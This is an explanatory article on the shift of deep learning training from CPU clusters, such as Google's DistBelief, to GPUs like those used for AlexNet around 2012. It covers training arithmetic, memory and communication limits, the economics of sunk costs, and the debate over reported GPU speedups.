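# How deep learning moved from CPU clusters to GPUs after 2012, and what that implies for today's AI hardware

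## How neural networks are trained and why the choice of chip matters

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting a neural network. The network consists of layers of simple units, linked by adjustable numbers called parameters, weights or connections. Since about 2012, deep learning has become the standard method for recognizing images and speech and for translating languages, and it underlies the language models behind today's chatbots.

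Large networks need a great deal of arithmetic, so the available hardware limits their size. Around 2012 the largest networks ran on thousands of ordinary server processors (central processing units, or CPUs). The most prominent example was DistBelief, a Google system that split the work on a single network across many machines. Within a few years the work moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), which their makers first designed to draw video games, and then to chips designed for neural networks, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Server chips that speed up one class of work are called accelerators. Companies have since bought accelerators on a far larger scale, and the move off CPUs is a natural precedent for what might happen to that hardware if a different learning algorithm replaced today's.

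### One training step

Training repeats one short procedure, often millions of times. In the forward pass, the program runs a batch of examples, say 100 photographs, through the network to get an answer for each. It compares the answers with the correct labels and computes a single number, the error, which is large when the answers are bad. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. It shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, then starts on the next batch.

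Training time goes mostly to multiplying and adding, as a small layer shows. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and every input connects to every output through its own weight, for a million weights in total. To compute one output, the program multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. One example therefore takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, and a batch of 100 examples takes 100 million of each. The whole calculation is one matrix multiplication of a 100-by-1,000 table (the examples) by a 1,000-by-1,000 table (the weights). The tables are dense, meaning that few of their entries are zero.

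The backward pass usually needs two more multiplications of the same size. One calculates how each weight affects the error, and the other calculates how each input affects it, which the program needs to continue to the previous layer. For N examples, P inputs and M outputs, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), gives 2NPM operations for the forward pass and 4NPM for the backward pass. That makes 600 million operations for the small layer. The first layer of a network needs only the calculation for the weights, because no layer comes before it. An Alignment Forum post, *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks*, confirmed this on a simple test network, where the backward pass took as many operations as the forward pass in the first layer and twice as many in the others.

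The remaining work is tiny. Updating the weights takes two operations per weight, or two million in all, about a third of one percent of the total. Most layers also apply a simple function to their outputs, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which adds perhaps 100,000 operations to the forward pass. Everything else is multiplication and addition inside matrix products. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022), Jeffrey Dean, who led Google's research division at the time, points out that this narrow range of operations lets engineers build chips for deep learning that would be useless for most other software. He adds that neural networks also tolerate imprecise numbers. They generally train well with 16-bit numbers, where many scientific calculations need 32 or 64 bits, and less precise multipliers take up less room on a chip.

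Running a trained network to get an answer is called inference. It uses only the forward pass, so it takes a third as much arithmetic per example as training, and Dean reports that 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers are often precise enough.

### CPU and GPU around 2012

The figures below compare a server CPU that Intel launched in early 2012 with two GPUs from NVIDIA, whose chips most deep learning researchers came to use. The GTX 580 was a gaming card. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to GPUs in 2012, was trained on GTX 580s. The standard version of the card had 1.5 GB of memory and cost $499 at its release in November 2010, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580*. The K20X was a server card, and its figures come from an NVIDIA datasheet (2013).

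| | Xeon E5-2670 (CPU) | GeForce GTX 580 (GPU) | Tesla K20X (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores, as the maker counts them | 8 | 512 | 2,688 |
| Peak operations per second (32-bit numbers) | about 333 billion | 1,581 billion | 3,950 billion |
| Memory | up to 384 GB | 1.5 GB | 6 GB |
| Memory speed | 51.2 GB/s | 192.4 GB/s | 250 GB/s |

Each core in a CPU of that generation can start eight additions and eight multiplications per clock tick, at 2.6 billion ticks a second, which determines the CPU's peak speed.

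CPU and GPU core counts are not directly comparable. A CPU core is a complete processor that can run its own program, take a different path from its neighbors at every decision, and draw on a large store of fast on-chip memory (a cache). A GPU core is little more than an arithmetic unit. The GTX 580 groups its 512 units into 16 blocks of 32, and Rupp explains in *FLOPs per Cycle for CPUs, GPUs and Xeon Phis* that each block drives its units in lock-step, so they cannot follow separate paths through a program. Software full of decisions, such as a database or a web server, therefore gains little from such hardware. Matrix multiplication, however, contains no decisions. In the small layer, all 100,000 sums (100 examples times 1,000 outputs) follow the same steps, and none has to wait for another.

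Matrix multiplication has a second advantage in how it uses memory. A chip's speed on a calculation is limited both by its arithmetic units and by how fast its memory can deliver the numbers. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* compares these limits using the number of operations a calculation performs per byte it moves. The forward pass of the small layer moves a million weights, 100,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs. At four bytes each, that is 4.8 MB for 200 million operations, or about 42 operations per byte. This is well above the GTX 580's threshold of about 8, its peak speed divided by its memory speed, so memory can keep the arithmetic units busy.

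With one example instead of 100, the chip still has to load all million weights but uses each only once, so the ratio drops to about 0.5 operations per byte. The GPU then runs at roughly 6 percent of its peak, and its lead over the Xeon shrinks to a little under four times, the ratio of their memory speeds. The lead could shrink further because this layer's weights would fit in the Xeon's 20 MB cache. This matters for inference, where a user is waiting and the program cannot always delay a request until 99 others arrive. A company could therefore sensibly train on GPUs and answer its users on CPUs.

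Newer chips need more operations per byte of data to reach full speed. By the textbook's figures, a recent TPU needs about 240 and NVIDIA's H100 about 300, compared with 8 for the GTX 580. Large matrix multiplications still do enough operations per byte, but a learning algorithm that used each number only once or twice would leave most of a modern accelerator idle.

Rupp's *CPU, GPU and MIC Hardware Characteristics over Time* compares high-end chips year by year and finds that GPUs were five to fifteen times faster than a single CPU in peak 32-bit arithmetic, with the widest gap around 2009. Because a GPU draws about twice the power of a CPU, he argues that one GPU should be compared with two CPUs, which halves the lead. For dense matrix multiplication, he puts the GPU's advantage per watt at three to four times. He concludes that the hardware does not support claims of gains much beyond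 tenfold, so a paper from this period that reports a fiftyfold speedup probably compared a well-optimized GPU program with a poorly optimized CPU one.

To use GPUs, programmers also had to rewrite their code with special tools, chiefly NVIDIA's CUDA. A company with years of CPU programs would have to count that labor as part of the cost of switching.

### Small memories and slow links

The table shows one reason CPUs stayed in use. In 2012 a server full of ordinary memory could hold a network that no single GPU could. A network with a billion weights takes up 4 GB at four bytes per weight, which is more than the GTX 580 can hold and most of what the K20X can hold. Training also needs space for results from the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a language model today with 64 layers, working on a batch of four million word fragments, would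 have to save about 84 terabytes of these results if it recomputed nothing. Engineers therefore save only some of them and recalculate the rest.

Keeping the weights in the server's main memory and sending them to the GPU when needed can erase the GPU's speed advantage. The card connects to the rest of the server through a link called PCI Express, and Rupp gives its speed as 8 GB/s in version 2 and at most 15.75 GB/s in version 3. Sending the small layer's 4.8 MB over version 2 takes 0.6 milliseconds, while the GTX 580 needs only 0.13 milliseconds for the arithmetic at peak speed. The Xeon, at its own peak, could do the whole forward pass in 0.6 milliseconds with no transfer.

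The alternative is to divide the work among several chips, which can be done in two basic ways. In data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the network and takes a different share of the examples. The machines then combine the changes they have calculated. For the small layer, each machine has to send a million numbers, or 4 MB, at every step. An ordinary one-gigabit network connection needs 32 milliseconds to carry them, while the GTX 580 could finish its calculations for 100 examples in about 0.4 milliseconds. Giving each machine more examples helps because it adds calculation without adding traffic. Faster networks and less frequent exchanges also help. Data parallelism doesn't work for a network that is too big for one chip, since every chip needs a full copy.

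Model parallelism splits the network itself, so that each chip holds only some of the weights. Suppose two GTX 580s each take half the inputs of the small layer. Each computes half of every sum, so they must swap these partial results, 400,000 bytes in each direction. The arithmetic falls from 0.13 to 0.06 milliseconds, but the swap takes 0.05 milliseconds over PCI Express. Unless the arithmetic and the swap can overlap, the second card adds almost no speed, though it doubles the memory. How To Scale Your Model works through the same split for two recent TPUs and finds that the swap takes longer than the arithmetic unless the layer has more than about 8,750 inputs. Adding inputs increases the arithmetic but not the number of partial results.

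CPU clusters also had slow networks, but a slow chip loses less computation while it waits. The faster the processor, the better the connections must be to make adding a second processor worthwhile. Many of the engineering choices in the years after 2012 follow from this.

### Money already spent

A company that already owned thousands of CPU servers in 2012 faced a different choice from one that owned none. The price of servers already bought, less their resale value, is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it, so it should play no part in deciding what to buy next. The company should instead compare the purchase price and running costs of new machines with the running costs alone of the old ones.

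Five of the Xeons above match one GTX 580 in peak arithmetic. A company with no hardware would buy the card, which costs $499, because the five Xeons would cost about $7,760 at Intel's list price of $1,552 each. A company that already has five idle Xeons would instead compare the card's price with the electricity it saves. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running around the clock for a year takes about $500 of electricity on the Xeons and $210 on the card. The card saves $290 a year, so it would pay for itself in about 21 months, not counting the work of rewriting software. These figures use peak speeds and the power ratings of the chips alone, and a real comparison would include servers, cooling and staff, but the two companies could still have good reasons to make opposite choices.

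So a firm that kept training on its existing CPUs for another year or two was not necessarily wasting money. Its mistake would have been to buy more CPUs for training because it had bought CPUs before. Training on the old machines is close to free only while they would otherwise sit idle. If the company's web services need those five Xeons, using them for training means buying others to replace them.

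Equipment becomes a stranded asset when new technology makes it lose its value before the end of its planned life, either because it costs too much to run, even if the hardware itself is free, or because there is no work left for it. Accountants may spread the price of a server over several years, so a company that retires it early has to record the remaining value as a loss at once, even though it paid the cash long before. The risk of stranding depends heavily on what else the equipment can do. A CPU server that is no longer needed for neural networks can run a database instead. A GPU can move to other heavy numerical work, such as weather simulation, if its owner has any. A chip that does little except multiply dense matrices keeps its value only while there is demand for that work.

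## Google's DistBelief, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 Google already owned data centers full of CPU servers for its search engine and other services. Jeffrey Dean, who had helped build the software that spreads Google's programs over those machines, began working on neural networks late that year. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, he recalled that his 1990 undergraduate thesis had compared model parallelism with data parallelism. He revived both ideas because he thought Google should use large-scale parallel computing to train bigger networks. He built DistBelief, which combines the two, with the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng and a group of Google engineers. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes its design and tests.

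### One network on many machines

To use DistBelief, a researcher defined the calculation that each unit performs in the forward and backward passes and chose how to divide the network among machines. The software then divided each machine's work among its processor cores, sent data between machines and synchronized them.

Each machine computes a share of the network's units. If a unit's output feeds units on other machines, its machine sends that output over the data center's cables once to each of them. The benefit of splitting a network therefore depends on how its layers connect.

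Dean and colleagues timed one training step of a speech recognition network on different numbers of machines. The network had 42 million parameters, and every unit of a layer connected to every unit of the next. It ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, which is an efficiency of about 28 percent. Adding more machines slowed training. Going from eight machines to sixteen halves each machine's arithmetic, but every unit still needs all the outputs of the layer below. The share of those outputs that a machine must receive from other machines rises slightly, from seven eighths to fifteen sixteenths.

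The largest image network that Dean and colleagues tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, ran just over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, an efficiency of about 15 percent. It could be spread over that many machines because its connections were local. Each unit in a filtering layer took input from a patch of 10 by 10 points in the layer below, so if each machine handles one region of the image, only the units near a border need values from another machine. A later blog commentary, *Google DistBelief paper*, calls the efficiency "pretty poor". Dean and colleagues attributed such losses mainly to uneven speeds across machines, since many machines wait for the slowest one at each phase of the calculation.

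### Many copies and a parameter server

Splitting the network shortens each training step, but the steps still run one after another. DistBelief therefore also ran several copies of the whole network at once, which is called data parallelism. The copies shared parameters through a parameter server, a group of machines that held the current value of every parameter. Each machine stored and updated one slice of the parameters, called a shard.

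The team named the training procedure Downpour SGD. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual name for batch-by-batch training. Each copy of the model fetches the current parameters from the shards, then runs a batch forward and backward to compute a gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the error would change with each parameter. It sends each part of the gradient to the shard that holds those parameters, and the shard adjusts them. Then the copy fetches fresh parameters and takes its next batch. The copies don't wait for one another, and neither do the shards, so the training is asynchronous.

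The shards keep this traffic manageable. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a billion-parameter network trained on DistBelief with 256 shards and five copies of the network, each spread over 169 machines. At four bytes per parameter, each copy has to fetch 4 GB, which a single server with a one-gigabit connection would need 32 seconds to send. With the load spread over many shards, each of the copy's 169 machines fetches only the parameters it needs, about 24 MB, which the same kind of connection could deliver in well under a second. Copies can also fetch and send less often than once per batch, although Dean and colleagues did both at every batch in their tests.

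The drawback is that the copies work with outdated parameters. While one copy calculates its gradient, the others are changing those parameters. If 200 copies run at equal speed, each gradient arrives after about 199 other updates. The shards can also be out of step, because one may have applied more updates than another. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theoretical support for training a neural network this way, but report that it worked very well in practice. The commentary on their paper suggests why. Each update only adds a small change to a parameter, and the order of additions doesn't affect the total. Early in training, when the gradients are steep, a slightly old one is still useful. Near the end, the gradients are small, and old ones can keep the parameters from settling at the best values.

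An existing method called Adagrad helps at that stage. It gives every parameter its own step size, which after K updates equals

γ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_K²)

where g₁ to g_K are the gradients that the parameter has received so far and γ is a constant. A parameter with past gradients of 3 and 4 gets a step size of γ/5, while one with gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 gets 2γ, ten times as large. Parameters that have had large gradients therefore take smaller steps, and all the steps shrink as training goes on. The formula uses only numbers that a shard already has, so the shards need no extra communication. Dean and colleagues suspect that Adagrad steadies the parameters that asynchronous updates would otherwise throw about. They also began each run with a single copy, for about ten hours in the speech tests, before adding the rest. With both measures in place, they had almost no trouble with unstable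 training.

The team also built Sandblaster, a framework for methods that compute a gradient over a very large batch before updating any parameter. They used it for L-BFGS, an older algorithm that chooses each step using a history of recent gradients. A coordinator program gives each copy a small portion of the batch and another when it finishes, so faster machines do more of the work. Toward the end of the batch, the coordinator gives the remaining portions to several copies at once and uses whichever result arrives first. The shards do the arithmetic on the parameters, following short commands from the coordinator. Because the copies fetch parameters only once per batch, Sandblaster needs much less network traffic than Downpour.

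### Why the design suited a shared fleet

A data center that runs many jobs at once is poorly suited to a calculation in which every part must finish on time, because machines slow down when other programs use them, and some break. Dean and colleagues designed both procedures to work even when copies of the model run at different speeds, go offline, or restart at random.

Suppose each machine has a one in a thousand chance of stalling during any given step. Le and colleagues ran five copies of their model on 845 machines, 169 per copy. If all 845 had to finish before the next step could start, stalls would delay about 57 percent of steps. With asynchronous training, a stall delays only the copy in which it happens, so each copy would lose time on about 16 percent of its steps. The 169 machines within a copy still have to keep pace with one another, which is one reason to run many copies of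 moderate size instead of splitting one copy across more machines.

Google had no software that could do this, so Dean and colleagues wrote their own training software from scratch to run on existing servers. They had considered MapReduce, Google's system for processing large data sets on many machines, but judged it poorly suited to a calculation that repeats the same steps over and over. They also rejected GraphLab, a system for computations on general graphs, because it could not take advantage of the regular structure of a neural network.

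### Speech training against one GPU

Dean and colleagues tested the whole system on the speech network, with 1.1 billion training examples, and compared it with the same network on a single GPU. They wanted the best accuracy in the least time, whatever hardware that required.

The slowest method Google tried was training one copy of the model on eight CPU servers without asynchronous training, and a single GPU was faster. Downpour with 20 copies did much better, and L-BFGS with 2,000 copies was faster again. The fastest run used Downpour with Adagrad and 200 copies. With a cluster, Google reached the same accuracy as the GPU in less than a tenth of the time.

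The cluster needed a great deal of hardware. Dean and colleagues plotted the hours each method took to classify 16 percent of sound frames correctly against the number of machines and cores it used. Their axes run to 6,000 machines and 12,000 cores. If the largest runs came close to those limits, they kept only about two cores busy per machine, as one might expect of a job that shares its servers with others. Downpour with Adagrad was the best choice with up to 2,000 cores, but they thought L-BFGS might do better with about 30,000.

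Two thousand cores are equivalent to 250 Xeon E5-2670 chips, with a list price of about $388,000. If each of the 200 copies ran on eight machines, as the single copy did, the fastest run would have used 1,600 machines, not counting the parameter server. It was ten times as fast as the GPU, so it would have used 160 machine-hours for every GPU-hour. The result is strong evidence that asynchronous training works, and it shows that a company with enough servers could train a model much faster, but the cost comparison strongly favors the GPU.

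### Faces and cats in YouTube frames

In the experiment that made the project famous, Le and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They wanted to find out whether single units would come to respond to particular kinds of object, such as faces, without labels marking which frames contained them.

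The network had nine layers and a billion parameters, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. Each unit in the first layer took input from a region of only 18 by 18 pixels, which reduced traffic between machines. Image networks with such small regions usually reuse the same weights at every position, but Le and colleagues gave each position its own, hoping the network would learn to recognize objects despite more kinds of change than a shift in position. That choice accounts for much of the parameter count. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores. The five copies left at most 155 machines free, so some of the 256 shards must have shared machines with each other or with the copies.

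Le and colleagues then ran 37,000 test images through the network, of which 13,026 were faces. The unit that best separated faces from other images was right 81.7 percent of the time. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8 percent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74 percent. When they removed the frames with faces and trained again, the best unit dropped to 72.5 percent, which is good evidence that the detector came from the faces in the videos. The best units for cats and human bodies reached 74.8 and 76.7 percent on test sets with the same 64.8 percent baseline. None of these units is an accurate detector by itself. The scores are also inflated because the researchers used the test images' labels to pick the best unit and its threshold, although the simple filters had the same advantage.

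In a later stage, Le and colleagues retrained a network of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It classified 15.8 percent of the images correctly among about 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3 percent for the previous best and less than 0.005 percent for random guessing. Without the earlier training on unlabeled images, the same network reached 13.6 percent, so about two thirds of the gain came from training a very large network on labeled images alone. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the network reached 19.2 percent with that earlier training and 16.1 percent without it, compared with the existing record of 16.7 percent.

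Markoff (2012) covered the cat unit for the New York Times in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, linking the work to the falling cost of computing and the huge clusters in data centers. By then Google had moved the project from its experimental X laboratory to the division that ran its search business, with image search, speech recognition and translation as possible uses. Ng was unsure that scale would be enough, and told Markoff that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

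### The case against GPUs

Dean and colleagues regarded GPUs as an established tool for networks of modest size, but objected to their limited memory. A GPU typically had less than 6 GB, and a network too large to fit lost most of the speed advantage to slow transfers between the card and the server. Researchers got around this by shrinking their data or their networks, which Dean and colleagues considered acceptable for speech but a poor solution for large images.

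The argument about GPU memory holds for the image network, whose 1.7 billion parameters take up 6.8 GB at four bytes each, before counting intermediate results. It doesn't apply to the speech network, whose parameters need about 168 MB. For that network, the cluster's only advantage was speed, which came from using hundreds or thousands of machines against one GPU. It would have been fairer to compare the cluster with several GPUs working together. Dean and colleagues mention groups of GPUs only as a way to train many small networks and average their predictions. They do not discuss splitting one large network across several GPUs, which is how a Stanford group repeated the YouTube experiment in 2013.

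Other Google researchers gave more practical reasons. *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, a 2011 tutorial by Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, lists cost, component reliability and programming difficulty among the reasons GPUs were still rare in computing clusters. It describes a choice between investing in GPUs and making CPUs fast enough for a cluster of them to perform as well, and leaves the question open. Senior and Mao later co-wrote the DistBelief paper.

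Their measurements show why the question was hard for a company like Google. They timed how long a trained speech network took to process one second of sound, which had to be less than a second for a live service. Ordinary code on one CPU took 3.89 seconds. After they tuned the code and switched most of the network to 8-bit numbers, it took 0.47 seconds. An NVIDIA Tesla C2070 took 0.49 seconds when it handled one frame of sound at a time, so the CPU was just as good for answering a user immediately. The GPU's time fell to 0.02 seconds when it handled 128 frames together. The CPU gained much less from batches and reached 0.36 seconds at best without task-specific shortcuts. Training always works in batches, and Vanhoucke and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs have a very large advantage in work that doesn't have to happen live.

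Google's speech group used GPUs for training. *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), by Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a network almost identical to the one in the DistBelief tests, with four hidden layers of 2,560 units. The group trained it on a workstation with four Tesla C2070 cards, using one card per training job. The network cut the word error rate on Google's voice search from 16.0 to 12.3 percent, and the group then ran it on Google's CPU clusters.

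One pass over the 5,780 hours of recordings took about 321 hours on one card. Jaitly and colleagues made six passes over a third of the data and four over all of it, equivalent to six full passes, or about 80 days. They called training time a significant hurdle to wider use of the method. For such researchers, a cluster that did the job in a tenth of the time was worth having even if it used its machines inefficiently.

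### What Google already owned

Dean has since given a simpler reason for the choice of hardware. In a recorded interview, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), he said that the team used 16,000 CPU cores "because that's what we had in our data centers". The cores were in general-purpose servers that Google would have owned even if no one there had trained a neural network. The servers also seem to have been easy to get, since Le and colleagues compared their network with two older kinds of method and ran those on 1,000 machines for three days as well.

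Borrowing existing servers was cheap, by a rough estimate. Google didn't publish the type of processor, so this estimate assumes the Xeon E5-2670. Sixteen thousand cores make 2,000 chips, which would cost about $3.1 million at list price. Running them for three days at 115 watts each would use about $1,700 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spreading the price of the chips over a four-year working life would add about $6,400 for those three days. A real bill would also include memory, cooling and staff, but would still be far less than the price of a new cluster of any kind. Using the existing servers was a sensible decision for a single experiment with an uncertain result and a network too large for one GPU.

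A GTX 580 takes 21 months to pay for itself against five Xeons if the Xeons would otherwise sit idle. If the Xeons train all year, buying five more for the company's other work adds $1,940 a year over four years. The card then pays for itself in under three months, as long as the network fits in its memory and someone has written the software.

The software was the only part of the investment that Google made specifically for training neural networks. DistBelief freed researchers from managing communication between machines, and each project that used it made it harder to switch to another system. However, it could not spread training over several GPUs, and Google replaced it within a few years.

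## AlexNet and the earlier GPU experiments, 2004 to 2012

University groups were running neural networks on graphics cards years before Google built DistBelief, and some of DistBelief's builders knew that work firsthand. Andrew Ng had published a study of GPU training at Stanford in 2009. Its acknowledgments thank Quoc Le, later the lead author of the YouTube experiment, for helping assemble the hardware. The early studies reported that a GPU was 10 to 70 times as fast as a CPU. Intel's researchers, measuring the same kind of arithmetic, found that it was less than four times as fast. This difference explains much of why a university lab and a company like Google chose different hardware.

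### Before and after CUDA

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a gaming card, the ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, to find text in images. Their network examined an 11-by-11-pixel window around each point and classified the point as text or not. Graphics chips of the time could only draw, so Oh and Jung had to express the arithmetic as drawing. They stored the weights and the inputs as two textures, which are images that the chip normally pastes onto surfaces, then told the chip to draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For each pixel, the chip ran a small program called a pixel shader, which normally computes a color. Their shader instead multiplied a row of weights by a column of inputs and added up the products, so the finished image was the matrix product.

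The card was about 20 times as fast as the CPU, although Oh and Jung don't say which CPU they used. Creating the textures took 88 percent of the card's time, and the matrix multiplication took 6 percent. Dean lists the result among the early successes of GPUs in deep learning, but the card only ran a network that had already been trained elsewhere.

Until 2007, programmers could use a GPU only through graphics operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). That year NVIDIA released CUDA, which let them write for the GPU in a language much like C instead of working with textures and rectangles. The programmer writes one function, and the chip runs it in thousands of parallel threads, grouped into blocks that share a small, fast memory.

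Fast programs were still hard to write in CUDA. On the cards of 2008, each block had only 16 KB of fast memory, and the chip reached full speed on its main memory only when neighboring threads read neighboring numbers. NVIDIA's 400 series, released in 2010, added a general cache, which reduced some of this work. Cireşan's group found that its program ran two to three times faster just by moving from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480.

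### Gains of 10 to 70 times

*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) dealt with deep belief networks, which learn from unlabeled examples one layer at a time. Published networks of this kind had one to four million parameters, and the Stanford group wanted 100 million.

Their main obstacle was the slow link between the server's memory and the card. They reported that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5 percent of that time spent on arithmetic. The true share must have been higher, because the two billion operations would take at least 2 milliseconds at the card's peak speed, but transfers clearly took most of the time. So they kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large, infrequent loads.

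They then timed a GTX 280 against a dual-core CPU running a highly tuned matrix library. For the smallest layer, with 0.6 million weights, the GPU was 12.9 times as fast. For the largest, with 45 million, it was 72.6 times as fast and took 29 minutes per million examples, compared with almost 35 hours on the CPU. For a four-layer network of about 100 million parameters, training time fell from several weeks to about a day. Networks in which each unit saw only a patch of the image sped up only about tenfold, because they break the work into many small matrices.

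Raina and colleagues' timings suggest that the GPU's speedup over the CPU grew from 16 to 73 times mostly because the CPU slowed down. Between a layer of 4 million weights and the largest one, the CPU's time per weight rose almost fourfold, while the GPU's fell by 13 percent. They instead attribute the larger gains to the GPU's better use of large matrices.

At IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Cireşan and his co-workers tested whether ordinary training on labeled examples would work for deep networks if they did enough of it. They used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and trained networks of up to 12 million weights on a GTX 280 GPU. They slightly distorted the digits before every pass so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 percent. The previous record was 0.39 percent and had needed a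 more complicated method. Training the best network took 114.5 hours on the GPU, which ran the training steps 40 times as fast as the CPU. The same run on the CPU would have taken about six months.

The group moved on to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and reuse each filter's weights at every position. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports GPU speedups over compiler-optimized CPU code of just over 10 times for small networks, which fit well in the CPU's cache, and more than 60 times for huge ones. One pass through a set of photographs of toys took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. This speed let the group train the same network 100 times from different random starting points, five passes each, to see how much the results varied. The runs would have taken two years on the CPU,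 but they amount to about 12 days on one card, and the group had four.

By early 2012, GPU-trained networks were winning on harder tasks. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged the answers of 25 networks, which took 37 hours to train on four GPUs, and misread 0.54 percent of German traffic signs, half the human error rate. An earlier version had won a contest on such signs in 2011. Schmidhuber's own survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), describes that win as the first superhuman result in a controlled contest of visual recognition. The group also estimated that training on a set of about a million Chinese characters would have taken more than a year without its GPU code.

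Speech researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft also trained their networks on GPUs in these years, as did Jaitly and colleagues at Google.

### Intel's objection

A group at Intel, whose main business was CPUs, disputed figures like these in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim et al., 2010). They took 14 common calculations that split easily into parallel parts and tuned each for both a GTX 280 and Intel's four-core Core i7-960. On average the GPU was 2.5 times as fast. Two of the 14 ran faster on the CPU, and only one ran more than ten times as fast on the GPU.

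For neural networks, the average matters less than the results for the two calculations they use most. In dense matrix multiplication, the GPU performed 364 billion operations per second and the CPU 94 billion, making the GPU 3.9 times as fast. In convolution, it was 2.8 times as fast. Like Rupp, Lee and colleagues attribute many of the larger reported speedups to poorly tuned CPU code. They add that comparing a powerful GPU with a laptop's CPU also distorts the result.

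The test favored the GPU by leaving out the time for moving data to and from the card. However, a blogger writing as mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that Intel had compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent CPU. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify the larger claims of GPU speedup. The GTX 580, which came out five months after Intel's paper, has 1.7 times the peak speed of the GTX 280. If its matrix multiplication improved in proportion, it would be 6.6 times as fast as the same CPU. Richard Vuduc and colleagues at Georgia Tech made a similar comparison in "On the Limits of GPU Acceleration", as Feldman (2010) reported in *GPU Computing II*.

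Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of CPU program. The Core i7-960 has four cores, and each can apply one instruction to four numbers at a time. A program that uses one core and handles one number at a time can therefore reach at most a sixteenth of the chip's peak speed. In a 2012 paper, Cireşan and colleagues put the GPU speedup at 50 to 100 times "over serial code", meaning programs of this kind. Dividing by 16 gives three to six, which is close to Intel's result.

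| Study | GPU | What it was compared with | GPU faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, running a small network | Radeon 9700 Pro | unnamed CPU | about 20 times |
| Raina and colleagues, deep belief networks | GTX 280 | two cores, tuned library | 13 to 73 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues, fully connected networks | GTX 280 | Core 2 Quad | 40 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues, convolutional networks | GTX 480 and 580 | Core i7-920, compiler-optimized code | 10 to 60 times |
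| Lee and colleagues, matrix multiplication | GTX 280 | Core i7-960, four cores, tuned code | 3.9 times |

Intel's figure is the better measure of the chips, but a researcher in 2010 could not buy a perfectly tuned CPU program for convolutional networks. Cireşan's group had to write its own code either way, and an ordinary effort gave far better results on the GPU than on the CPU. At Google, by contrast, Vanhoucke and colleagues had the skill to make CPU code for speech recognition eight times faster, so GPUs offered them an advantage much closer to Intel's estimate, and they already had the CPUs.

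### AlexNet's two cards

The network now known as AlexNet is named after Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes how they trained it for the 2012 round of an annual contest based on ImageNet. The contest gave entrants about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to household objects, and tested their programs on another 150,000.

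AlexNet has 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, so every unit in them takes input from every unit in the layer before. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) estimates that convolutional layers do 90 to 95 percent of the computation in such a network but hold only about 5 percent of the parameters. Convolutional layers therefore do many operations for each byte of weights, which suits a GPU.

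AlexNet was trained on two GTX 580 cards in one machine. Each card had 3 GB of memory, twice as much as the standard version, but the network was still too large for one of them. The parameters take up only 240 MB, but training also stores their gradients and a running average of past updates, which brings the total to 720 MB. For a batch of 128 images, the units' outputs add about 330 MB, and the backward pass needs about as much again. That makes roughly 1.4 GB before any working space for the convolution code, for which the paper gives no figure.

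The researchers therefore split the filters in each layer evenly between the two cards. To limit traffic, they let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer take input from both cards, but those in the fourth and fifth take input only from their own card. The fully connected layers take input from both. This is model parallelism, but the researchers also changed the network itself by removing connections that would have required too much traffic. The cards could also read each other's memory directly, without going through the server's.

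Training took five to six days and made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, or about 108 million images in all. The two cards together therefore processed 210 to 250 images per second, and a batch of 128 took a little over half a second. Based on the layer sizes, the forward and backward passes need about four billion operations per image, so the cards sustained roughly a trillion operations per second, about 30 percent of their combined peak.

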